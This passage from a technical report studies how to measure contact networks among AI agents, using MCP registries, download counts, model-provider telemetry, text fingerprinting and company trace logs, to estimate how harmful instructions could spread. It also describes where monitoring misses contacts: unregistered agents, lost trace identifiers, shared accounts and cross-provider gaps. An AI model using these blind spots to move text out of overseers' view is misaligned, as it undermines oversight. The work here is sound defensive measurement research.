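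A single operator can thus lower the estimated threshold by almost a third without any text passing between agents. An analyst can look for such structures, for example by removing addresses that forward nearly all their income and groups of payers that send one recipient the same amount, then recomputing the degrees. But real customers of a fixed-price service also send it identical amounts, so the second filter needs more evidence, such as that the wallets have never paid anyone else or received their money from a common source.

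## Reading tool registries and download counts

Agents that write code or do office work rarely have a reason to post on Moltbook or pay from a public wallet, but many use MCP servers, which can act as shared resources. Developers publish thousands of these servers openly. Public sources give researchers a fairly good list of which servers exist, but only a very rough estimate of how much agents use each one.

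### Taking a census of servers

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes a census by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers MCP servers published between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects with at least one star (a user's mark of interest) and the words "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README, the file that introduces a project. Adding servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, brought the total to 73,338 candidates.

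Stein then removed duplicates and projects without stars, and used a language model to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code and to extract the tools that each remaining README described. Stein also excluded projects that did not clearly describe any tools. This left 19,388 servers, 26% of the candidates, with 177,436 tools. About seven in eight of the servers came from GitHub.

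To check coverage, Stein compared the census with two well-known lists of servers. The GitHub search or Smithery had already supplied all 1,366 servers from the lists. This suggests that the census covers prominent servers well, but it is little evidence about obscure ones. The census cannot include servers that companies keep in private repositories for their own agents, and Stein treats it as a lower bound.

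To find out how popular the servers are, Stein then looked for each one on npm and PyPI, the main public archives of JavaScript and Python packages, which publish download counts. Only 3,854 servers, or 20%, had a match. The other 15,534 may still have users, since people can run a server directly from its source code or connect to one that somebody else hosts.

The matched servers had 78 million downloads in 16 months, with monthly downloads rising from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Official servers, those published by registered companies such as Stripe or GitHub, have less than 5% of all tools but received 45 million of the downloads. Downloads were even more concentrated among individual servers. The top 1% received 79.3% of downloads on npm (13 servers) and 42.9% on PyPI.

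Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance tools make up 18% of the tools but only about 5% of server downloads. Stein also sorted tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account of the same study, puts the starting share at 24%. Servers that can execute payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

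A language model did the sorting. Fourteen human validators, who did not see its answers, agreed with it on a server's kind of work in 78% of cases. Because a small number of servers account for most downloads, a few wrong labels could shift these shares, as Stein acknowledges.

### Placeholders and duplicates

Counting entries in registries without such checks gives a much larger number. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) copied six marketplaces over 14 days in the summer of 2025 with a program called MCPCrawler. The program has a separate module for each marketplace, because some offer an API and others only web pages. Several marketplaces also limit how much one visitor can copy. Sending requests from multiple internet addresses and varying the search terms brought in 18% more entries.

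Many servers appear on more than one marketplace. MCPCrawler matches them by GitHub address. If the address is missing or mistyped, it compares names, descriptions, authors, licences and dates of activity, merges pairs that are similar enough, and leaves borderline cases to a person. It then excludes projects with only an initial commit and an empty README, unmodified copies of other projects, unmodified templates, and projects with no changes in the last 12 months.

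| Marketplace | Servers listed | Servers that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 7,223 | 43% |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 3,765 | 26% |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 2,588 | 38% |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 3,576 | 59% |
| MCP Servers | 2,136 | 997 | 47% |
| Cursor.directory | 1,600 | 1,197 | 75% |
| All six, without duplicates | 16,950 | 8,060 | 48% |

More than half of the listed servers were placeholders, abandoned or otherwise of little value. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that the program detected invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

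The figure for abandoned servers is less reliable. MCP was only about ten months old at the time of the crawl, so a project unchanged for 12 months must predate the protocol and can hardly contain a working MCP server. Yet Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the servers that passed their filter had been inactive for over a year. Either the filter let these projects through or some of the dates are wrong. The filter would also pass a server that its developer abandoned after three months.

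The overlap between marketplaces is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of figures. In the introduction, 41.9% of projects appear on more than one marketplace and 6.9% on four or more, but in the results the shares are 32.3% and 5.5%. Neither set fits the table, where the six marketplaces together have 19,346 listings that passed and 8,060 distinct servers, or 2.4 listings per server. Even with the higher shares, the average could not exceed about 2.05. One possible explanation is that some marketplaces list the same server twice.

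Even so, adding up the marketplaces' totals would count the average server more than twice. A census based only on MCP.so, the largest, would miss about 10% of the valid servers listed across the six marketplaces.

### Installs and calls

npm's *numeric precision matters* defines a download count as the number of times npm's servers successfully sent out a package file. The count includes requests from automated build servers, from mirrors (sites that keep a copy of the archive) and from robots that download every package for analysis. It excludes installs from a copy already cached on the user's computer. npm recommends using the numbers only as "directional indicators of package popularity". *Download pumping*, from the security company Tenable, describes attackers who inflate the count by publishing many harmless versions of a package so that mirrors and scanners fetch each one.

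Download counts leave out packages that companies install from a private mirror. They also leave out agents' connections to remotely hosted servers and the built-in connectors to outside services in chat products such as claude.ai, since neither requires a download. Stein concludes that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones companies use in routine work.

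Even a perfect count of installs would be a poor guide to how often agents call a tool. Suppose one team runs 500 tasks, each on a fresh virtual machine where the agent installs a server and calls it once. Another team installs the same server on one computer and runs 500 tasks there, with 20 calls each. The first team produces 500 downloads and 500 calls, while the second produces one download and 10,000 calls.

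Smithery allows a rare comparison of downloads with uses, because it counts uses of the servers it makes available, including hosted ones. Stein reports in the main text that software and IT account for 90% of downloads and 80% of uses on Smithery, and concludes that the download data lean slightly towards developers. But an appendix table gives software and IT only 65% of Smithery uses by server, or 75% by tool. The comparable download shares are 90% and 94%, so the gap is about 20 to 25 percentage points rather than 10. Scientific and technical work accounts for 3% of downloads and 23% of Smithery uses by server.

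Some of this gap may come from timing, since the Smithery data cover January to August 2025 and the downloads run to February 2026. Smithery's users may also differ from other people who run agents. Still, a use on Smithery is closer to a tool call than a download is, and the comparison suggests that ranking tools by downloads overstates how much agents use the ones programmers install.

### The Codex burst of May 2026

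Download counts can differ greatly from actual use, as they did in spring 2026 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex is an agent rather than an MCP server, but npm counts its installs the same way. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a page that tracks coding agents, shows daily installs of Codex jumping from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million during the period 30 April to 6 May, then falling back. The peak week had 130.5 million installs.

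Some people took this for a surge in users. TickerTrends' *OpenAI Codex Surpasses Claude Code in Downloads Following April 30 Inflection* reported 86.1 million downloads for the week ending 3 May and credited a new feature with "a product-driven inflection in adoption".

The burst appears in npm's own counts, which several sites republish. The monthly figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *@openai/codex* page and an earlier copy of that page. The weekly figures come from DepScope and Socket, two services that check packages for security problems.

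| Date of the copy (2026) | Period | npm downloads of Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | previous month | 9,642,498 |
| 30 April | previous week | 5,964,882 |
| 3 May | previous week | 18,356,422 |
| 22 May | previous month | 241,971,080 |
| 5 September | previous week | 14,145,356 |

The reports agree well. If Amplifying's peak week directly follows TickerTrends' week, the two weeks total 217 million downloads. Adding the other 16 days of the month at slightly under 1 million a day gives about 232 million, within 5% of the monthly count of 22 May.

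New users cannot explain 130.5 million downloads of the Codex npm package in one week. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI put Codex's weekly active users at more than 5 million in early June. Even if all of them had used the npm package, which they did not, that would be about 26 downloads per user that week.

Amplifying attributes the burst to automated builds around a new release, for example because some widely used software started to install Codex every time it ran. It inferred this from the shape of the curve. npm's data cannot confirm it, because a request for a package's downloads returns only the package's name, a start date, an end date and a total (Linsley, 2025, *How We Track Billions of Downloads*).

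The republished pages help rule out two other explanations for the burst in downloads. The first is a flood of new versions, each fetched by mirrors and scanners, but DepScope listed only seven more versions of Codex on 3 May (2,271) than on 30 April (2,264). The second is that OpenAI publishes builds for different operating systems under one package name, so a single install may count as two downloads. That could at most double the count, and OpenAI was already doing it before the burst, since a Socket page from 20 April shows such a Windows build.

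At about the same time, weekly npm downloads of Claude Code fell from about 13 million to 8 million. TickerTrends took this as a sign that developers were moving to Codex. Amplifying points out that in late April Anthropic had started to recommend installers that do not use npm, so the npm count no longer included some Claude Code installs. Codex's apparent gain in users probably came from downloads by machines.

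Codex had more downloads in its peak week than all 3,854 matched MCP servers combined had in 16 months. A similar burst in one MCP server's package would put that server at the top of any ranking by total downloads. Ranking servers by median weekly downloads would prevent this, since one extreme week barely changes a median, but it would not help with a package that build servers install every day.

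### What the counts add to a contact graph

The counts roughly rank servers by popularity, which helps show where to look for shared resources. Inferring contacts from the ranking is much harder, mainly because each installation is a separate copy. If a thousand people install a server for editing files, their agents work on a thousand different sets of files and have no contact through it. Agents are in contact only if their copies lead to the same place, such as one company's document store, or if they all connect to one hosted server that keeps what they write, a kind of server that download counts miss.

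Some servers, such as one that only reports the weather, cannot carry text between agents. Stein's classification of tools can help identify these, though most servers offer both reading and action tools. General-purpose servers, whose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, are the most difficult case. Many of them let an agent use a web browser, so it may read text from any other agent that writes on the web. Download counts don't record which pages it visited.

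The counts also don't show whether the same agents use several servers. Suppose two document stores have 1,000 agents each. If no agent uses both, a harmful instruction in one store stays there. If one agent uses both and copies text between them, the instruction can reach all 1,999 agents. Each store has the same number of users in both cases. Guo and colleagues found that 80.9% of 341 clients (the programs that connect agents to servers) support only one connection at a time. An agent limited to one server at a time would seldom carry text between servers. However, the study counts each client once, whether it has ten users or a million.

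An error in the number of users also distorts the estimated epidemic threshold. If all n users of a store read everything that the others write, each has a degree of about n, so the store adds about n² to the sum of the degrees and n³ to the sum of their squares. If downloads overstate the users tenfold, the store's contribution to the first sum is a hundred times too large and its contribution to the second is a thousand times too large. When this store dominates the network, the estimated threshold is a tenth of the true value, and the network seems far more vulnerable to epidemics than it is. Missing a large hosted server has the opposite effect. Statistical methods can reconstruct agents' degrees from totals, but only if the totals are roughly right.

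Registries partly record one kind of contact, in which an agent reads text that another agent wrote. An agent that connects to a server receives descriptions of its tools, and if a coding agent wrote those descriptions, every agent that loads the tools reads its text. Coding agents now help to write many of these servers. Stein found traces of AI assistance in the first month of work on 28% of all servers and on 62% of those created in February 2026. These traces show only that an agent worked on the project, not that it wrote the descriptions. They also miss many cases of AI writing. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified 85 READMEs as AI-generated, but only 24 of these projects had such traces.

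Learning which agent called which server, and what text came back, requires records from someone who handles the calls. The operator of a hosted server sees every agent that connects to it but not what those agents do elsewhere. A model provider sees the calls its model makes to many servers.

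## Reading a model provider's telemetry

A language model cannot run tools itself, so when an agent needs to open a file, the model writes a request with the tool's name and arguments, such as the file's path. The customer's program runs the tool and sends back the result, usually with the instructions and the conversation so far. The model then requests another tool or gives its final answer. Each round passes through the company that hosts the model, so the company's telemetry (the usage records a service collects automatically) can include the input text, the tools the model called, their arguments and the results.

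Suppose a support agent summarizes a complaint in a ticket and a billing agent later opens it. If both run on the same provider's models, the provider's records contain the summary twice, first as a tool-call argument when the support agent creates the ticket and then as a tool result when the billing agent reads it. But neither record names the other agent, and the ticket would look the same if a person had written it.

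The provider also doesn't know what the customer's program does between requests. The program may send some steps to another company's model, ask a person to approve an action, or skip a tool call. Anthropic could not tell whether customers' programs made the financial trades that its model Claude ordered, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its records were security tests.

A provider also cannot see how a customer has divided work among agents. Two requests from one account a minute apart may come from the same agent, from an agent and a helper it started, or from two unrelated agents. This is why Anthropic could not group its API calls into sessions. A request that begins with the whole text of an earlier one is probably the same agent's next step, but this clue is lost if the program shortens the history to save money or starts a helper with a fresh prompt. The second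 case matters more here because starting a helper is the kind of contact one would want to record.

### Anthropic's agent studies

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each call with its instructions and conversation history, rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved. Anthropic then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could.

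Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. That figure is probably too high, because in the checks Claude sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, but almost never missed one. About 0.8% of the calls, or 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

None of these figures is a count of contacts. Some clusters describe agents that probably have contacts, such as those that monitor email and alert operators to urgent messages. These agents read text from whoever writes to them, including other agents, but a cluster's average scores include no information about the senders. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent that one company built to serve thousands of others might not appear, however many calls it made.

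In the study's Claude Code sessions, Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because most turns are short, a daily contact graph probably links many sessions that never had each other's text in memory.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. The researchers compared these labels with telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code.

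One of the nine kinds is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Together with testing it makes up 5% of sessions, so at most about 20,000 sessions had orchestration as their main purpose. This is a poor estimate of how many sessions involved contact between agents, because each session gets only one label. A session that builds a website with the help of five subagents counts as building. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which would include most agents started by scripts or other agents.

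Even so, a provider could derive some contacts from records like these. A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, and many of those actions read or edit files. If one session writes a file and a later one reads it, that is a contact under the rule *Share-Borne AI Virus* used in its experiments. For one person on one computer, the provider could identify these contacts from the file's path and the time of each read and write. Two colleagues usually have separate copies of a project, so the provider would have to compare the contents of the files to find contacts between their sessions.

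### Codex, OpenRouter and Comet

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, comes close to measuring the number of agents per person. It counted how many Codex turns each user had running at once in the week before 11 June 2026. Two turns counted as concurrent if they belonged to different threads (separate conversations, each with its own workspace) and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organizations never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11% never ran two at once, and nearly 29% ran five or more at some point.

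These are counts of nodes. The threads are largely independent and may have no contact unless they edit the same files or the user copies an answer from one into another. The use of skills is a better sign of contact. Skills are folders of reusable instructions that Codex loads for a particular kind of task, and people can pass them on to others inside or outside their company. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June.

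As with the tool descriptions on MCP servers, an agent that wrote a popular skill would be a hub. OpenAI could presumably count the users of each skill, but Johnston and colleagues give figures only for broad categories, such as preinstalled and custom skills. These figures do not show whether a thousand people use one custom skill or each has their own.

All of these studies cover a single company's models. OpenRouter passes requests on to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so its records can show an account that uses one company's model for planning and another's for writing code. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes OpenRouter's records of over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For each request, the researchers had the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the model ended its reply by calling a tool,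 but not the text. A separate system at OpenRouter sorted about 0.25% of prompts and responses by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt, and gave the researchers only the labels.

This metadata doesn't show which agents are in contact. Two agents that exchange messages all day look the same in it as two busy agents that have never met. The records don't identify agents either, because a whole company may share one account. OpenRouter does process the text of prompts, and it gives a discount to users who let it analyze theirs. If a roughly random half of its users had agreed, both sides would be available for only about a quarter of the contacts between users.

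Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that carries out tasks on websites. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent's use on desktop computers from 9 July to 22 October 2025. They measured overall adoption from the records of all Comet users, which cover millions of people and hundreds of millions of queries. They studied occupations in a random sample of 100,000 users. They also took another sample of 100,000 agent users and classified their agentic queries by task.

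The Comet data are relevant to measuring contacts because they include the websites on which the agent worked. One could use them to draw a two-sided graph of agents and websites. The top five sites account for 97% of queries about music but only 28% of those about managing accounts. Like the graph of shared communities on Moltbook, this graph would show only who might have read whom. Agents that start playlists on the same music site are not in contact, but agents that edit the same online document are. To tell these cases apart, Perplexity would need to know which page each agent visited and whether it wrote anything there.

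The agent in this period also worked in a single web environment, so it probably carried little text from one site to another during a task. On 23 October 2025 Perplexity began rolling out a version that can work across several tabs, so the earlier data may understate how easily text now moves between sites.

### Sampling by call

Anthropic points out that a random sample of tool calls overrepresents agents that make a lot of them, such as coding agents that edit the same files over and over. If 90 deployments make 10 calls each and another 10 make 1,000 each, about 92% of the calls in a random sample would come from those 10 deployments.

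| | Deployments | Calls each | All calls | Share of sampled calls | Weight per call | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90 | 10 | 900 | 8% | 1/10 | 90% |
| Heavy | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 92% | 1/1,000 | 10% |

Heavy deployments are 10% of all deployments but supply 92% of the sampled calls. Weighting each sampled call by one over the total number of calls its deployment made corrects this imbalance. In a sample of 1,090 calls, about 1,000 come from heavy deployments, which made 1,000 calls each, and have a total weight of 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. The other 90 come from light deployments, which made 10 calls each, and have a total weight of 90 × 1/10 = 9. Heavy deployments then have 10% of the total weight, which matches their share of deployments.

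This weighting works only if each call carries an identifier for its deployment, and a customer account is a poor substitute. Suppose each heavy deployment has its own account, but one company runs all 90 light ones under a single account. The data then seem to contain 11 deployments, 10 of them heavy, and weighting by account gives a share of 91%, which is hardly better than no weighting.

Small samples are also a problem. If the provider samples 1% of calls, about nine in ten of the light deployments contribute none. The weighted share is still right on average, but all the information about the 90 light deployments comes from about nine calls.

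How much this distorts a contact graph depends on whether the agents that make many calls also have many contacts. Suppose each agent's calls in the example network of 10,000 agents are proportional to its degree. An analyst who samples calls and records the degree of the agent that made each one finds a mean degree of 24.8 instead of 5, and a second moment of about 2,262 instead of 124. The estimated threshold is then 24.8/2,262, or 0.011, when the true value is 0.040, so the network seems almost four times as vulnerable as it is.

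If an agent's calls are proportional to its contacts, sampling by call picks agents in proportion to their degree, just as following a random contact does. The sample mean of 24.8 is then already the second moment divided by the mean, so the threshold is 1/24.8, or 0.040, without any weighting. However, nobody has shown that calls are proportional to contacts, and coding agents are a reason to think they often are not. An agent that edits files alone for hours makes thousands of calls and may have no contacts. Too many such agents in the sample would make the average degree look much too low, but they would not change the threshold, since an agent with degree zero adds nothing to the mean or to the second moment.

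Counting tokens, as Aubakirova and colleagues do, gives busy agents even more weight than counting calls. If agents resend the whole conversation at each step and every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 10 steps sends 55,000 tokens in total and one that takes 100 steps sends about 5 million. The second agent makes 10 times as many calls but sends about 92 times as many tokens.

Sampling people instead of calls, as Yang and colleagues did for their study of tasks, keeps heavy users from being overrepresented in the sample. But they still count for more if the results are reported as shares of queries. On average, users who had Comet from the first day made nine times as many agentic queries as those who got it when it opened to everybody.

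### Matching text between agents

A provider often holds both halves of a contact, so it could try to match them by their wording, much as plagiarism checkers do. It would cut everything its models write into overlapping runs of, say, 20 words, and store a fingerprint of each run (a short number computed from the words) with the time and the deployment. It would then fingerprint the new text in each incoming request the same way and look for matches. If the support agent writes a run of words at nine o'clock and the billing agent receives it at ten, the provider draws an arrow from the support agent to the billing agent.

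This method is attractive because it doesn't depend on the channel. It would find contacts through emails, tickets, web pages and shared files without any knowledge of the customers' systems. It would also find contacts between agents of different companies, which no company's own logs would fully record.

Two agents will almost never write the same 20 words by pure chance, but they will often do so because both are using common text, such as a software licence, a standard piece of code or a polite refusal. Instances of the same model may also give nearly the same answer to the same question. The example network has 50,000 arrows, counting each direction separately, among almost 100 million ordered pairs of agents. A matcher that wrongly links one in a thousand ordered pairs therefore adds about 100,000 false arrows, twice the number of real ones.

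How much this matters depends on which agents the false arrows connect. If the arrows are spread evenly, the average degree triples to 15, but the threshold only moves from 0.040 to about 0.046. The effect is much larger if they come from one licence notice that 300 of the ordinary agents keep writing into files and reading back. The matcher then links all 300 to each other in both directions. This adds only about 90,000 arrows, but each of these agents now looks like a hub with a degree of 303, and the threshold falls to 0.005, an eighth of the true value. To remove these arrows, a filter could drop passages that many agents wrote without having received them first. Dropping every passage that many agents wrote would also remove instructions that are spreading from agent to agent.

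Quotations cause a different kind of error. If agent A quotes a news article in a report and agent B reads the article itself, the matcher finds text from A's report in B's input, although B never saw the report. If the provider ignored all text that A had read before writing it, it would miss an agent that forwards a harmful message word for word. As a compromise, the provider could require at least one matching run to contain words that A added, such as a greeting or a heading.

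Exact matching can find contacts even when agents paraphrase. If C reads A's text and passes it on to B in its own words, the contacts from A to C and from C to B can both match exactly. Recognizing the paraphrase is necessary only for tracing the idea from A to B. Exact matching fails when the text changes between sender and receiver, for example because a tool translates or shortens it or a person retypes it. It also fails for messages too short to fingerprint, such as "approved" or the amount of a refund. If the matcher misses a random half of all contacts, the estimated threshold doubles to 0.08, unless the provider knows the miss rate and corrects for it. The provider could measure that rate by having its own test agents exchange known messages through ordinary channels.

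Looser matching would catch more altered text, and companies can do it on real data. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, used pairs of nearly identical opening queries to compare two Perplexity products on the same task. But those queries resemble each other because people wanted the same thing done, which doesn't require any text to pass between the two agents. Nearly identical requests also tend to produce similar answers, which a loose matcher could easily mistake for contact.

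A provider cannot detect contacts between its agents and agents on another provider's models, because one company has the output and the other has the input. If three providers each host a third of the agents, and contacts form regardless of provider, each provider can see about a ninth of all contacts, and the three together can see a third. In the example network, each would find about a third of its own agents' contacts and estimate a threshold of about 0.11 instead of 0.040, which makes the network look safer than it is. The providers could compare fingerprints with each other, but customers may object to that even more than to having their text compared with other customers' text inside one company.

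None of the Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Perplexity studies reports a measurement of this kind, so the error rates that determine whether text matching would work are unknown. The most important of these is the share of matches that come from common text. A company that runs both the support agent and the billing agent has an easier task, because its ticket system probably records which account wrote each ticket and which opened it, whatever models the agents run on.

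## Joining the logs of one organisation

A company can see what its agents do between requests to a model, which a provider cannot, and it often already has the records, scattered over several systems. The agents' own software may write traces, each of which records one task as a set of linked, timed steps called spans. When the billing agent handles a refund, its trace might have one span for the whole run and, inside that, a span for each request to the model, one for opening the ticket and one for issuing the refund. Each span has a start and end time, the trace's identifier, its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. An analyst can use the parent links to rebuild the task as a tree.

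Tool servers log the calls they receive. Ticket systems, document stores and mail servers usually keep access logs, which show what each account created, changed, sent or opened, and when. Companies kept these logs for their staff long before they had agents, so the logs also cover agents whose developers never set up tracing. But a log entry identifies only an account, which may belong to an agent, a person or both.

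### What the spans identify

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for traces and other telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI give the fields of a span standard names, so that a company can combine logs from different vendors' software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the span for an agent's run, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls and searches of a data source. These are the most useful fields for a contact graph:

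| Field | What it identifies | Span | When software records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | the agent | agent run | if applicable |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | the session or thread | agent run | when available |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | the tool | tool call | recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | the individual call | tool call | recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | the database, document collection or website | agent run, search | if applicable |
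| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | the documents that a search returned | search | only if the company opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | what the agent sent to the tool and got back | tool call | only if the company opts in |

The agent identifier roughly corresponds to a deployment and the conversation identifier to a session, so an analyst can use either as the nodes of the graph. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's glossary of these fields, has no field for the agent's owner, so a company has to add the owner from its own records.

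The conventions do not list an agent identifier among the fields for tool calls and searches. To find out which agent made a call, the analyst follows the parent links up to the span for the agent's run. If the software doesn't record that span, the analyst can tell which task the call belongs to but not which agent made it.

Software that follows the conventions also leaves out prompts and model outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. A default log of the billing agent's search would record that it searched the ticket collection at 09:20, but not which tickets came back. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference to it on the span. A company that does this could later match text between its own agents, as a provider might.

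The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that they now have their own repository. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, that repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. The field names above come from the text published before the move. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing software not to switch to a newer version by default, so two agents at one company may use different names for the same field.

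### From log rows to arrows

Building the graph takes three steps:

1. Give each agent one stable identifier, and list every name it has in any log, such as its identifier in the spans, its account in the ticket system and its mailbox.
2. Within each trace, find the places where one agent calls another. Draw an arrow from the caller to the agent it called, and one back if a reply returned.
3. Across traces, sort the events on each document, mailbox or stored record by time. Draw an arrow from each agent that wrote something to each agent that later read it.

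Suppose a company has these rows for one morning. All of them are invented.

| Row | Time | Log | Trace | Name in the log | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:50 | documents | none | svc-billing | opens the daily summary |
| 2 | 09:00 | spans | T1 | support-v2 | asks the translation agent for a translation |
| 3 | 09:01 | spans | T1 | translator | replies |
| 4 | 09:03 | tickets | none | svc-support | writes ticket 17 |
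| 5 | 09:20 | tickets | none | svc-billing | opens ticket 17 |
| 6 | 09:22 | mail | none | svc-billing | sends email 5 |
| 7 | 10:00 | mail | none | svc-report | opens email 5 |
| 8 | 10:05 | documents | none | svc-report | writes the daily summary |
| 9 | 11:00 | documents | none | svc-support | opens the daily summary |

The company's list of names shows that support-v2 and svc-support are the same agent. The nine rows then give five arrows between four agents:

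| Arrow | Rows | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| support → translation | 2 | direct request |
| translation → support | 3 | direct reply |
| support → billing | 4 and 5 | ticket |
| billing → reporting | 6 and 7 | email |
| reporting → support | 8 and 9 | daily summary |

Row 1 produces no arrow because the billing agent opened the summary before the reporting agent wrote that morning's version. The billing agent probably read the previous day's version, and a longer log would show this.

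The trace shows only the first two arrows. The other three connect separate tasks, and a trace normally ends with its task. The five arrows form a loop, so an error in a ticket can pass through billing and reporting and return to the support agent in the daily summary.

The support agent has an in-degree and an out-degree of 2, and each of the other three agents has an in-degree and an out-degree of 1. The formula for one-way contacts gives a threshold of 5/7, or about 0.71. The threshold is used here only to compare correct and faulty versions of the graph. If the analyst skips the first step and treats support-v2 and svc-support as two agents, every node has an in-degree and an out-degree of 1, and the threshold rises to 1.

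The second step draws arrows only between agents that called each other, because two agents can share a trace without reading each other's text. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM in which an orchestrator splits a user's request among five specialized agents. If the specialists exchange text only with the orchestrator, there are 10 arrows and the threshold is 10/30, or 0.33. Linking every pair of agents in the trace would give 30 arrows and a threshold of 0.2. The specialists may also delegate work to one another, so the correct threshold could lie between these two values.

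Documents with several authors complicate the third step. If two agents edit a file before a third opens it, the third may see text from both or only from the second. A version history can show whose text remained. Without one, the analyst can draw arrows from every earlier editor, which gives too many, or from the last editor only, which may give too few.

### What goes missing

The trace identifier often gets lost when one agent calls another. Each agent in the IBM system writes its own log, and Siddharth and colleagues note that following a request across agents means joining those logs. They add that passing the trace identifier along with the agents' messages would let an analyst follow requests directly. Without that, an analyst who relies on shared traces would see no contact between agents that work together. The paper lists only five of the six agents as recording traces. The sixth,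 which generates schemas (descriptions of what a data source contains), would be missing from the graph or appear only as the target of other agents' calls.

There is now a standard way to avoid the loss in calls to MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol documentation specifies where a message carries the trace's identifier, so that the server's steps can join the same trace. Some software already did this. The standard doesn't help with stored text unless the company also writes the identifier into each ticket or file.

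Missing document identifiers are probably harder to fix. The data source field does not always identify even the store reliably, because it should contain the agent system's own name for the store rather than its name in the database. Two agents on different platforms may therefore record different names for the same store. The opposite error happens with local files. OpenTelemetry has a field for the address of a resource that an MCP server offers, and one example it gives for this field is the path of a report in a user's home folder. Two computers can each have a file at that path without any text passing between them.

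If the log shows only which store an agent searched, the analyst can't tell whose documents it read, but can sometimes still calculate the threshold. Suppose 40 agents each write documents to a store, and each makes one search that returns documents by five other agents. Every agent then has an in-degree of 5, so the one-way formula gives a threshold of 1/5, or 0.2, whether the searches return work by many authors or always by the same few. Linking every writer to every reader would instead give each agent an in-degree of 39 and a threshold of 0.026, while leaving the store out would give no contacts at all. Search spans often include a setting called top_k, usually the maximum number of documents returned, which limits how many authors one search can reach. When in-degrees vary, the analyst again has to know whether the agents that read from the most others are also read by the most others.

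Tool arguments and results can sometimes stand in for the missing identifiers. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the steps of a task from its log by linking an earlier output to any later call that contains the same filename, web address or storage identifier. It keeps weaker matches, such as shared search terms, separate as candidate links. Wu and colleagues use this rule within single logs, but a company could also apply it to calls by different agents. To test the rule, they have annotated 234 links in 10 logs by hand, and the full evaluation is still under way.

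Unapproved agents are a different kind of gap, because the company may not know that they exist. If an employee connects an agent to her own account, the access logs include the agent's contacts but show them as her opening and writing documents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into an agent's software from logging at a boundary, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through. Boundary logging can record agents that nobody registered, if their calls go through the gateway.

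In the morning's log, each of these gaps would look different:

| Gap | Arrows lost | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| The translation agent starts a new trace when the support agent calls it | support → translation, translation → support | The translation agent has no contacts |
| The log omits which document the support agent opened | reporting → support | The reporting agent reads but nobody reads its text |
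| The reporting agent runs under an employee's login | billing → reporting, reporting → support | The reporting agent is absent, and the billing agent's email seems to go to a person |

Any one of them raises the estimated threshold from 0.71 to 1. The last two also remove the loop.

If several agents share one service account, contacts among them look like an account reading its own documents, and their contacts with all other agents are attributed to what looks like a single, highly connected agent. Some companies also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, which loses contacts. If they keep one trace in ten at random, a direct request within one trace has a 10% chance of being in the data. A write and a later read are in two different traces, so the chance of having both is 1%. Complete access logs avoid this loss, so they are worth using even when the spans contain document identifiers.

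### Checking with marked documents

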